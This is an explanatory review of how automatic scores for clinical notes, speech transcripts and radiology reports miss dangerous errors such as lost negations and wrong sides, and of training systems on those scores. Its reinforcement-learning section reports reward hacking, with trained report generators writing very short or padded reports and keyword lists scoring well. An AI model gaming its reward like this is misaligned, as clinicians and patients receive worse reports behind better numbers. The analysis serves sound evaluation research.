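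## Do scores for other clinical documents fail in the same way?

Scores for visit notes, simplified medical text and dictation largely fail in the same way. They average over many words or concepts, so one dangerous change lowers the score only slightly, and most give that change no more weight than a harmless one. These documents also introduce problems that are rare or absent in radiology. A visit note can put a true statement in the wrong section, and some scores that concentrate on medical terms discard the word "no" before comparing the texts.

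| Document | Text it should match | Usual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note drafted from a recorded consultation | A clinician's note on the same visit | ROUGE, BERTScore, BLEURT, MEDCON |
| Discharge summary | A clinician's summary of the same hospital stay | Much the same as for visit notes |
| Simplified medical text | A simpler version of the same text | BLEU, SARI, BERTScore |
| Transcribed dictation or conversation | The words spoken | Word error rate |

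BLEURT is a model trained to predict people's quality ratings. SARI compares the words that a simplification adds, keeps and deletes with those in the original and the reference. Only dictation has a single correct text, so harmless rewording is mainly a problem when scoring the other three. None of the experiments below used discharge summaries, so the argument against their scores is based on the formulas they share with the others.

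### Why MEDCON can reward an invented finding

MEDCON measures how many medical concepts two notes share. As *ACI-BENCH* (2023) describes it, a program looks for terms from the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical thesaurus, by matching strings of text. It keeps only certain groups of concepts, such as anatomy, drugs, devices and disorders, and then calculates an F1:

MEDCON = 2 × shared concepts / (concepts in candidate + concepts in reference)

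MEDCON, as defined, does not check for negation. "No chest pain" and "chest pain" contain the same concept, so deleting "no" leaves the score at 1. CheXbert and RadGraph can label a finding as absent, so MEDCON is weaker than either on this kind of error. MEDCON's concept groups also exclude doses.

An invented normal finding can even raise the score. Suppose a doctor hears a heart murmur, and the reference note contains ten concepts, including "heart" and "murmur". A draft that leaves out the heart examination but includes six of the other concepts scores 12/16, or 0.75. If the system then invents the sentence "Heart: no murmur", which contradicts what the doctor heard, two more concepts match and the score rises to 16/18, or 0.89.

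### Defects planted in visit notes

In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues tested such scores on 40 reference notes from the *ACI-BENCH* collection. They work at Suki AI, a company whose software drafts visit notes, and they chose defects that its users complain about. They added one defect at a time to an otherwise unchanged note and scored the result against the original. Instead of MEDCON, they used a simpler concept score based on a list of medical words plus doses and laboratory values. The table shows how far each score fell from a perfect 1 for six of the eleven defects and a control.

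| Change to the note | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment or plan sentence moved to the history | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| History sentence moved to the assessment and plan | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| Normal examination finding invented | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Detail such as a dose or side deleted | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Patient's sex changed | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
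| Reason for the visit rewritten as a full sentence | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| Control: 15% of words deleted at random | 0.081 | – | 0.125 |

No defect lowered any of these scores by more than 0.037. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words regardless of order, so moving a sentence cannot change it. ROUGE-L depends on order, and moving a 17-word sentence within a 500-word note would lower it by about 0.034, whether or not the new position suited the sentence.

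An accurate sentence can still cause problems if it is in the wrong section. If "I recommend Robitussin" appears in the history, a colleague who reads only the plan will miss the recommendation. Of the 480 Suki users who left an unfavourable comment, about 10% complained about misplaced content. This problem rarely arises in radiology scoring because it often covers only the findings section.

ROUGE-1 does react in the control, which deletes 15% of the words. The deletion leaves precision at 1 and lowers recall to 0.85, so F1 falls from 1 to 0.919 (1.7/1.85). This drop of 0.081 is exactly what Gupta and colleagues measured. By the same arithmetic, adding any 17-word sentence to a 500-word note lowers F1 by about 0.017, whether the sentence is true or invented.

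One of the stylistic defects lowered the ROUGE-1 score most. Rewriting the reason for the visit as a full sentence lowered it more than four times as much as deleting a detail such as a dose or side of the body.

Adding an invented normal finding to the note did not lower the concept score. Gupta and colleagues expected that the score might rise, but their test could not show this because every altered note began as a perfect copy, which already had the maximum score of 1. An increase like the one in the murmur example can happen only when the draft is imperfect.

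They also tried language model judges. Judges that each looked for one narrowly defined defect found a median of 95% of the planted defects. A judge asked only whether content was in the wrong section found all 126 misplaced passages, but it also flagged 28 of the 40 unaltered notes. Judges of radiology reports, too, often caught more errors but raised more false alarms. Planted defects may also be unusually easy to find. The narrow judges found only 13% of the misplaced sentences that clinicians had marked in the original notes, and only 24% of their flags were right.

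Some flags on the unaltered notes are correct, because the reference notes have faults. Clinicians confirmed at least one unsupported sentence in 32 of the 40 notes and at least one missing fact in every note. One note records a tender left wrist in a patient who came in about pain in the right arm.

### Simplified text with the wrong disease

Dahan, Toledano and colleagues (2026), in *Translate or Simplify First*, had language models translate and simplify texts between English and French. They checked 500 English outputs from GPT-3.5 by hand, half medical and half from Wikipedia, and found six that reversed or changed a claim. In one, a sentence about treating pneumonia became one about treating a urinary tract infection.

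Dahan and colleagues write that BLEU and BERTScore remain high in such cases, but this is an assumption, because they report no scores for the six outputs. For the pneumonia example, they write only that BERTScore "would register" the two sentences as similar. BLEU, however, can be calculated from the published sentences. The reference describes the antibiotic amoxicillin as an alternative to cotrimoxazole, another antibiotic, for outpatients with pneumonia. The output makes the same statement about outpatients with a urinary tract infection, and its BLEU-4 is 0.32.

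That score is not high in absolute terms, but correcting "a urinary tract infection" to "pneumonia" raises it by less than 0.01, to 0.33. The corrected version matches one more word but is three words shorter, so it gets a larger brevity penalty. The wrong version also scores above the 0.27 that GPT-3.5 averaged on the medical texts with the same prompt.

Dahan and colleagues compared the outputs with the reference simplifications rather than the French originals, so a poorly matched reference could also explain the change of disease in this example.

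In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 646 pairs of true and false answers to medical questions. The two answers typically differ by one edit, such as "with" changed to "without" before "head injuries". The median ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, was 0.95 between paired answers, which shows that a false medical claim can keep a near-perfect score. It doesn't show how often models make such errors, because the pairs were selected for high overlap.

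### Word error rate and a lost "no"

Developers of speech recognition mostly use word error rate (WER). A program finds the smallest number of edits that turns the transcript into the words spoken, and divides it by the number of words spoken:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A lower word error rate (WER) is better. Suppose a doctor dictates, "She has no penicillin allergy and takes the tablets daily." The sentence has ten words, so omitting any one of them gives a WER of 10%.

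| Transcript | Clinical meaning | WER | Medical WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has penicillin allergy and takes the tablets daily. | Invented allergy | 10% | 0% |
| She has no penicillin allergy and takes tablets daily. | Unchanged | 10% | 0% |

The last column follows *MedWER* (Behling, 2026), which restricts the calculation to a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. The program deletes every other word from both texts before it counts errors. "No" and "the" both disappear, so the invented allergy does not raise the error rate. The list also excludes standalone numbers and versions of a diagnosis that differ only by side. The medical rate can therefore miss a lost negation, a swapped side or a wrong dose.

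The restriction does help with drug names. Behling treats a multi-word name as one unit, so writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" counts as a complete miss instead of one wrong word out of two. Such errors have little effect on ordinary WER, because medical terms made up only 2.7% of the words in one set of simulated consultations.

### Do clinically weighted error rates work better?

*A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary WER with an error rate for clinical terms. One person read 100 surgical case reports aloud, and eight systems transcribed the recordings. Two reviewers then looked for errors that a reader would not notice and that could affect care. The two error rates in the table are medians.

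| System | WER | Clinical-term error rate | Transcripts with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-5 | 4.1% | 3.6% | 30% |
| Heidi Health | 5.4% | 5.7% | 54% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 9.3% | 19.4% | 53% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 9.3% | 13.1% | 48% |
| Tortus | 11.5% | 19.4% | 62% |
| Whisper | 11.7% | 21.5% | 44% |
| Dragon Medical One | 12.8% | 10.7% | 68% |
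| Amazon Medical Transcribe | 14.9% | 24.0% | 68% |

Heidi Health's WER was less than half of Whisper's, but more of its transcripts contained a significant error (the confidence intervals overlap). Across the eight systems, Kendall's tau between the ranking by WER and the ranking by share of transcripts with a significant error is 0.47. For the clinical-term rate, tau is only 0.18. The difference is entirely due to Dragon, a product built for medical dictation, which handled terminology well but tied for the highest share of transcripts with a significant error. Without Dragon, tau is 0.33 for both rates. These figures are rough because there are so few systems, but they provide no evidence that counting clinical terms separately improves the ranking.

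One likely reason is that many dangerous errors are not errors in terminology. Laboratory results and other investigations accounted for 30% of the significant errors, more than any other category. In one, a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 0.57 became 9.57. In another transcript, "nodal metastasis" (cancer in the lymph nodes) became "no metastases".

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians rate how far transcription errors changed their understanding of a patient's condition. The clinicians rated 298 things patients had said in consultations, and 278 of these were used to compare the ratings with automatic scores. With signs reversed where necessary so that 1 is best, WER's correlation with the ratings (tau) was 0.21, BERTScore's was 0.23 and BLEU-4's was 0.13. A version of WER that gives important words more weight reached only 0.23.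 The best result, 0.42, came from a model that checks whether each text implies the other.

In one case, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "Not throat", which the system transcribed as "not so". The clinicians rated the error significant, but the word error rate (WER) was only 12%. In another, "been feeling fine" became "it's sitting fine", which changed nothing clinically but gave a WER of 33%. The dangerous transcript did better than the harmless one on all 28 scores in the study. Ellis and colleagues chose the pair to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

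A language model judge tuned on the clinicians' ratings matched their agreed rating in 45 of 50 test cases. The clinicians had agreed on 79% of the full set before they discussed their differences.

A weighted score can also avoid dilution. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts transcription errors into three levels: those that change only the wording, those that change how a listener understands it, and those that change the outcome. The worst error sets the base score, and the number of errors can add less than a third of a level. Trivial errors therefore cannot outweigh one that changes the outcome, however many there are or however long the transcript is. The levels are for speech in general, so clinicians would need to decide which errors belong in each level of a clinical version.

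Transcription errors can carry over into the visit note, which word error rate (WER) doesn't measure. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to 272 simulated consultations and used the same model to write the notes at every noise level. Mild noise raised WER from 16.5% to 17.3%, while the share of notes rated unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. Slightly louder noise raised WER to 18.0%, but the unsafe share fell to 25.7%. In one example, the transcript lost the word "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the note recorded a rash that the patient had denied. GPT-5.2 rated the notes, so some of the increase could be false alarms.

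*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* found that about 20% of transcription errors in simulated clinic visits reached the note. It also weighted the errors in the notes by potential harm, which slightly changed the platforms' ranking. Platform A had a lower error rate than platform C (16.7% against 22.1%) but a higher harm-weighted score (0.16 against 0.14). Both gaps are small compared with the variation between visits.

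## What happens when systems are trained or ranked by these scores?

Developers use automatic scores to compare finished systems and, increasingly, to train new ones. If a score barely changes when a report names the wrong side, that weakness can affect both what a system learns and where it ranks. Training experiments have produced systems that exploit a score by writing very short or repetitive reports. There is much less evidence on whether such training also makes systems confuse left and right more often.

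### How a score becomes a training reward

A report-writing system usually learns first by imitation, adjusting itself to make each word of the radiologists' reports more likely. This stage also averages over words, so "left" counts no more than "the". Developers can then add reinforcement learning, in which the system writes its own reports and learns from their scores. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has four steps:

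1. The system writes several different reports for the same image. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, used eight per image, and Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, used four.
2. A scoring program compares each report with the reference. The score is the report's reward, R.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.
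4. Training makes reports with a positive advantage likelier and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A penalty also discourages the system from drifting too far from its starting point.

Suppose the system writes four reports about a right pleural effusion, and the reward is a word-matching score that falls by 0.04 when a report names the wrong side. The rewards below are invented.

| Side | Wording | Reward | Advantage |
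|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Close to the reference | 0.50 | +1.12 |
| Wrong | Close to the reference | 0.46 | +0.86 |
| Correct | Different from the reference | 0.20 | −0.86 |
| Wrong | Different from the reference | 0.16 | −1.12 |

Training would make the second report, which names the wrong side, more likely and the third, which is correct, less likely. On average, the correct side still has a small advantage (+0.13, compared with −0.13 for the wrong side), so training pushes somewhat toward naming the correct side, but it pushes more than seven times as hard toward copying the reference's wording.

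If all four reports had the same wording except for the side, dividing by the standard deviation would magnify even a tiny difference in reward, giving the correct side an advantage of +1 and the wrong side −1. A system can therefore learn to get the side right from a small penalty when little else varies. CheXbert F1 gives no penalty for the wrong side, so when it is the reward, two reports that differ only in side always get the same advantage, and the system has to rely on whatever it learned about sides from imitation.

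### Short reports, padding and keyword lists

Gundersen and colleagues trained the same chest X-ray system, RadVLM, with four different rewards. GLEU is related to BLEU. All scores in the table are out of 100, and CheXbert F1 covers all 14 labels.

| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
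| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

Training with RadGraph F1 as the reward cut the reports to less than half their original length. CheXbert F1 fell by about 15 points, which suggests that the shorter reports left out real findings. Even RadGraph F1 rose less than under the other three rewards, perhaps partly because the training used a stricter version of the score than the one in the table. Gundersen and colleagues saw strong signs of reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without writing better reports.

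CheXalign, a training method, used GREEN to judge which of two reports was better. According to Corbière and colleagues, reports grew up to 2.5 times longer under this training, mostly through repetition. GREEN divides the number of matched findings by the total number of matched findings and significant errors, which may explain the repetition. A report with three matched findings and one significant error scores 3/4, or 0.75. If it repeats the three correct findings and the judge counts them again, the score rises to 6/7, or 0.86, even though the error is still there.

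Guo and colleagues chose BLEU-4 as their reward after considering two clinical alternatives. They rejected RadGraph F1 because a list of keywords can score well on it. In their example, the reference describes a normal chest. A fluent, accurate candidate gets a RadGraph F1 of 0.500, while one that begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" gets 0.750. BLEU gives the fluent report the higher score, 0.167 against 0.029 for the keyword list.

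The example shows that RadGraph F1 can reward nonsense, but Guo and colleagues do not say that a trained system wrote it. When they trained a system with RadGraph F1, BLEU-4 rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.123, which would be surprising if the system had started writing keyword lists. F1 on the CheXpert labels also rose, from 0.474 to 0.480. They penalized the system for drifting from its starting point at least five times as strongly as Gundersen and colleagues did, which may be why RadGraph F1 did less damage in their run.

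Guo and colleagues' other alternative was CheXpert F1, which compares the same 14 kinds of label as CheXbert F1. Training with it repeatedly collapsed early on. They blame the wide spread of rewards among reports on the same image, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage formula divides by that spread.

They also argue that BLEU-4 favours clinically accurate reports. Before reward training, BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 agreed 75.6% of the time on whether a report was better or worse than its group's average, and 61.9% of the time on which of four reports was best. After training, these figures rose to 80.5% and 78.2%. Some of the rise could come from the trained system writing more uniform reports, since identical reports tie on both scores.

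Training on BLEU-4 improved the clinical scores. CheXpert F1 rose from 0.474 to 0.506 and RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246, so BLEU-4 was a reasonable choice among the rewards tested. But CheXpert F1 doesn't record which side a finding is on, so its increase doesn't show whether a system trained on BLEU-4 learns to tell left from right.

### Rewarding rare findings

Another approach gives some findings more weight in the reward. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a chest X-ray system called ARIVE with four rewards. One checks which parts of the image the system inspects. Two compare CheXbert labels, one for the system's written reasoning and one for its final report. The fourth is based on RadGraph. Unlike the CheXpert F1 runs by Guo and colleagues, this training did not collapse,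 perhaps because it combined several rewards.

The CheXbert rewards give more weight to rare findings. A finding's weight is proportional to 1/√q, where q is its share of all positive labels in the training data, so a finding that is 100 times rarer counts 10 times as much. The program multiplies every correct, invented and missed label by the finding's weight before calculating F1.

Huang and colleagues tested the weighting by retraining the system without it. They also removed similar weights from the image reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weighting the findings. On 142 test cases, the average F1 across the 14 labels fell from 0.444 to 0.400, while the F1 for all labels pooled together stayed at 0.505. This is consistent with the weighting mainly helping with rare findings. On the full test set, the average fell only from 0.408 to 0.400.

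Rarity is a poor measure of how much harm an error could cause. The weight for "fracture" is the same whether the report misses an old, healed rib fracture or a new one that needs treatment. Pulmonary edema can be an emergency, but it would get a low weight in a hospital where it is common. The weights also don't account for which side of the body a finding is on, so in ARIVE's training only the RadGraph reward could directly penalise a wrong side in the final report.

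### Does training make dangerous mistakes more common?

These training studies show that a reward can distort report length and that keyword stuffing can inflate RadGraph F1. They provide no direct evidence that training on a score increases dangerous single-word mistakes, because none of them counted wrong sides, lost negations or wrong severities before and after training.

In two published examples, an error disappeared after a system was trained on BLEU-4, a word-matching score. Before this training, the system that Guo and colleagues built placed a lung consolidation in the left lower lobe. Afterward, it described an opacity in the right lower lung, as the reference did. In the second example, "moderate" enlargement of the heart became "mildly enlarged", which also matched the reference. These are selected cases, so they show only that training on a word-matching score does not always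 make such errors worse.

The GREEN results from Gundersen and colleagues are broader but less direct. GREEN counts errors of location and severity against a report, and scores rose under three of the four rewards. Reports barely changed in length when BERTScore and GLEU were the rewards, so padding is an unlikely explanation. But GREEN also rises when a report matches more findings, which could hide an increase in errors about which side of the body a finding is on.

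A system trained on a score that never ranks a false report above a true one could still learn to leave out uncertain findings, which is dangerous when those findings are urgent. Suppose an image suggests a 20% chance of a pneumothorax. In about four out of five such cases, the reference report will read "No pneumothorax", so writing that sentence every time earns the highest average reward from a word-matching score. "Possible pneumothorax" would be more useful to a doctor, who would want to know about the 20% chance, but it doesn't exactly match either likely version of the reference.

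Researchers could test for these effects with existing training methods. They could train one system with a reward that accounts for whether a finding is on the left or right and another with a reward that does not, then have radiologists count the wrong-side errors in both systems' reports on the same images. Counting missed urgent findings in those reports would test the second concern.

### Rankings change with the score

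Even when a score isn't used in training, it can change which system appears best. The table shows some of the chest X-ray systems that Gundersen and colleagues compared. Its CheXbert F1 values are averages over the 14 labels, so rare findings count as much as common ones.

| System | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM, trained on RadCliQ | 59.2 | 25.8 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
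| Qwen3-VL, trained on RadCliQ | 55.8 | 22.5 | 22.3 | 25.8 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 48.9 | 16.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 |
| MAIRA-2 | 46.6 | 12.9 | 35.8 | 21.3 |
| CheXagent-2 | 37.4 | 20.1 | 38.7 | 29.9 |

Gundersen and colleagues adapted Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, to radiology only through the reward. It beats the three specialist systems at the bottom of the table on BERTScore and RadGraph F1, but has the lowest CheXbert F1 of all five. Its training reward, RadCliQ, includes both BERTScore and RadGraph F1, so it ranks high on them partly because it was trained to improve them.

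Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to count clinically significant errors in reports from ten systems on MIMIC-CXR. CheXagent-2 made the fewest, at 2.08 per report, but it has the lowest BERTScore in the table.

Radiologists can also disagree with a ranking. Huang and colleagues asked one radiologist to grade reports on 100 cases from 1 (unusable) to 5 (directly usable) without knowing who or what had written them.

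| Source of report | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | Radiologist's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIVE | 0.271 | 0.437 | 3.47 |
| PriorRG | 0.270 | 0.391 | 3.31 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.200 | 0.428 | 3.51 |
| Original radiologist | – | – | 3.88 |

PriorRG scored well above Qwen3.5 on RadGraph F1, but the radiologist preferred Qwen3.5. ARIVE beat Qwen3.5 on every clinical score in the study, yet the radiologist gave the two almost the same grade. Qwen3.5 mentioned 216 observations that were not in the reference reports, compared with 66 for ARIVE. The scores count all of these as mistakes, but a radiologist looking at the image may accept some of them. Because only one radiologist graded the reports, the small differences in grade are not reliable, but the grades do not support the large gap in RadGraph F1.

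The choice of score matters more when a company evaluates its own product. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* claims first place for the company's system on public chest X-ray reports, using the company's own score. That score ignores side of the body and severity when it compares diagnoses, so first place is weak evidence of how often the system gets either right.

Human evaluations are more informative here. The report cites an independent evaluation of the earlier Harrison.Rad 1, in which participants rated 65.4% of its drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports. Those figures don't depend on the company's score, but they may not apply to version 1.5.

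### High scores with little diagnostic ability

Palau and colleagues tested whether systems that score well on lower-back MRI reports can find disease. On one dataset, ChatGPT-5.0 and MedGemma-27B both had a BERTScore of about 92 out of 100. The researchers also asked models to name the discs affected by each abnormality. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of diseased discs found and the share of healthy discs correctly identified as healthy, was between 50% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

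The models mostly reported that discs were healthy, except at the two lowest levels, where disease is common. At the second-lowest disc, MedGemma-27B detected 74% of abnormalities but correctly identified only 34% of healthy discs as healthy. At the second-highest disc, it detected 2% of abnormalities and identified all healthy discs correctly. This pattern suggests it relied more on where disease usually occurs than on the image.

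A BERTScore of 92 is also less impressive than it seems. MAIRA-2, a chest X-ray system, averaged 90.5 on the same dataset, although one of its published lower-back reports begins, "The lungs are well expanded and clear." BLEU-4 scores were below 3 out of 100 for every system, which is not much help in choosing between them either.

Palau and colleagues warn that optimising for such scores risks rewarding fluent but wrong reports, though they did not test this. After they fine-tuned a model on report text, it began to mention discs that do not exist, but it was trained to imitate the text and was not rewarded for its score.

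### Most CT systems lose to a normal template

A normal template is a harder baseline than random guessing. Corbière and colleagues built one for each dataset from its training reports and used RadMatch to count its significant errors. They tested ten chest X-ray systems on three datasets and 13 CT systems on four, though not every CT system ran on every dataset.

| Scans | Runs | Significantly better than the template | Significantly worse than the template |
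|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 30 | 6 | – |
| CT | 41 | 2 | 38 |

On MIMIC-CXR, three systems had fewer significant errors per report than the template, which had 2.53. On CT scans, only two systems beat the template, both on CT-RATE, with 1.67 and 1.91 errors against its 2.11. The worst CT run had 3.2 more errors per report than the template.

The template misses every abnormality but adds no false ones. To beat it, a system has to report more correct significant findings than unsupported ones. No CT system recovered more than 38% of the significant findings in the references, and the systems added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported significant findings per report. Many of the unsupported findings seem to have little to do with the image. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the CT-RATE studies whose reference mentioned it, and in 49% of those whose reference did not. Merlin reported a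 removed womb in 86% of the patients whose reference described a prostate.

Some unsupported findings could be real ones that the radiologist left out. But on two of the datasets, between 43% and 69% of the unsupported findings would have to be real for even the most favourable run to tie with the template.

A system that scores worse than the template is not necessarily more dangerous. RadMatch's main count weights a missed finding and an invented one equally, so reporting an uncertain finding lowers the expected number of errors only if the finding is more than 50% likely to be right. For a life-threatening condition, a doctor may prefer several false alarms to one missed case, and the template misses every case. Corbière and colleagues suggest the more practical test of measuring how much reading and editing time a draft saves a radiologist.
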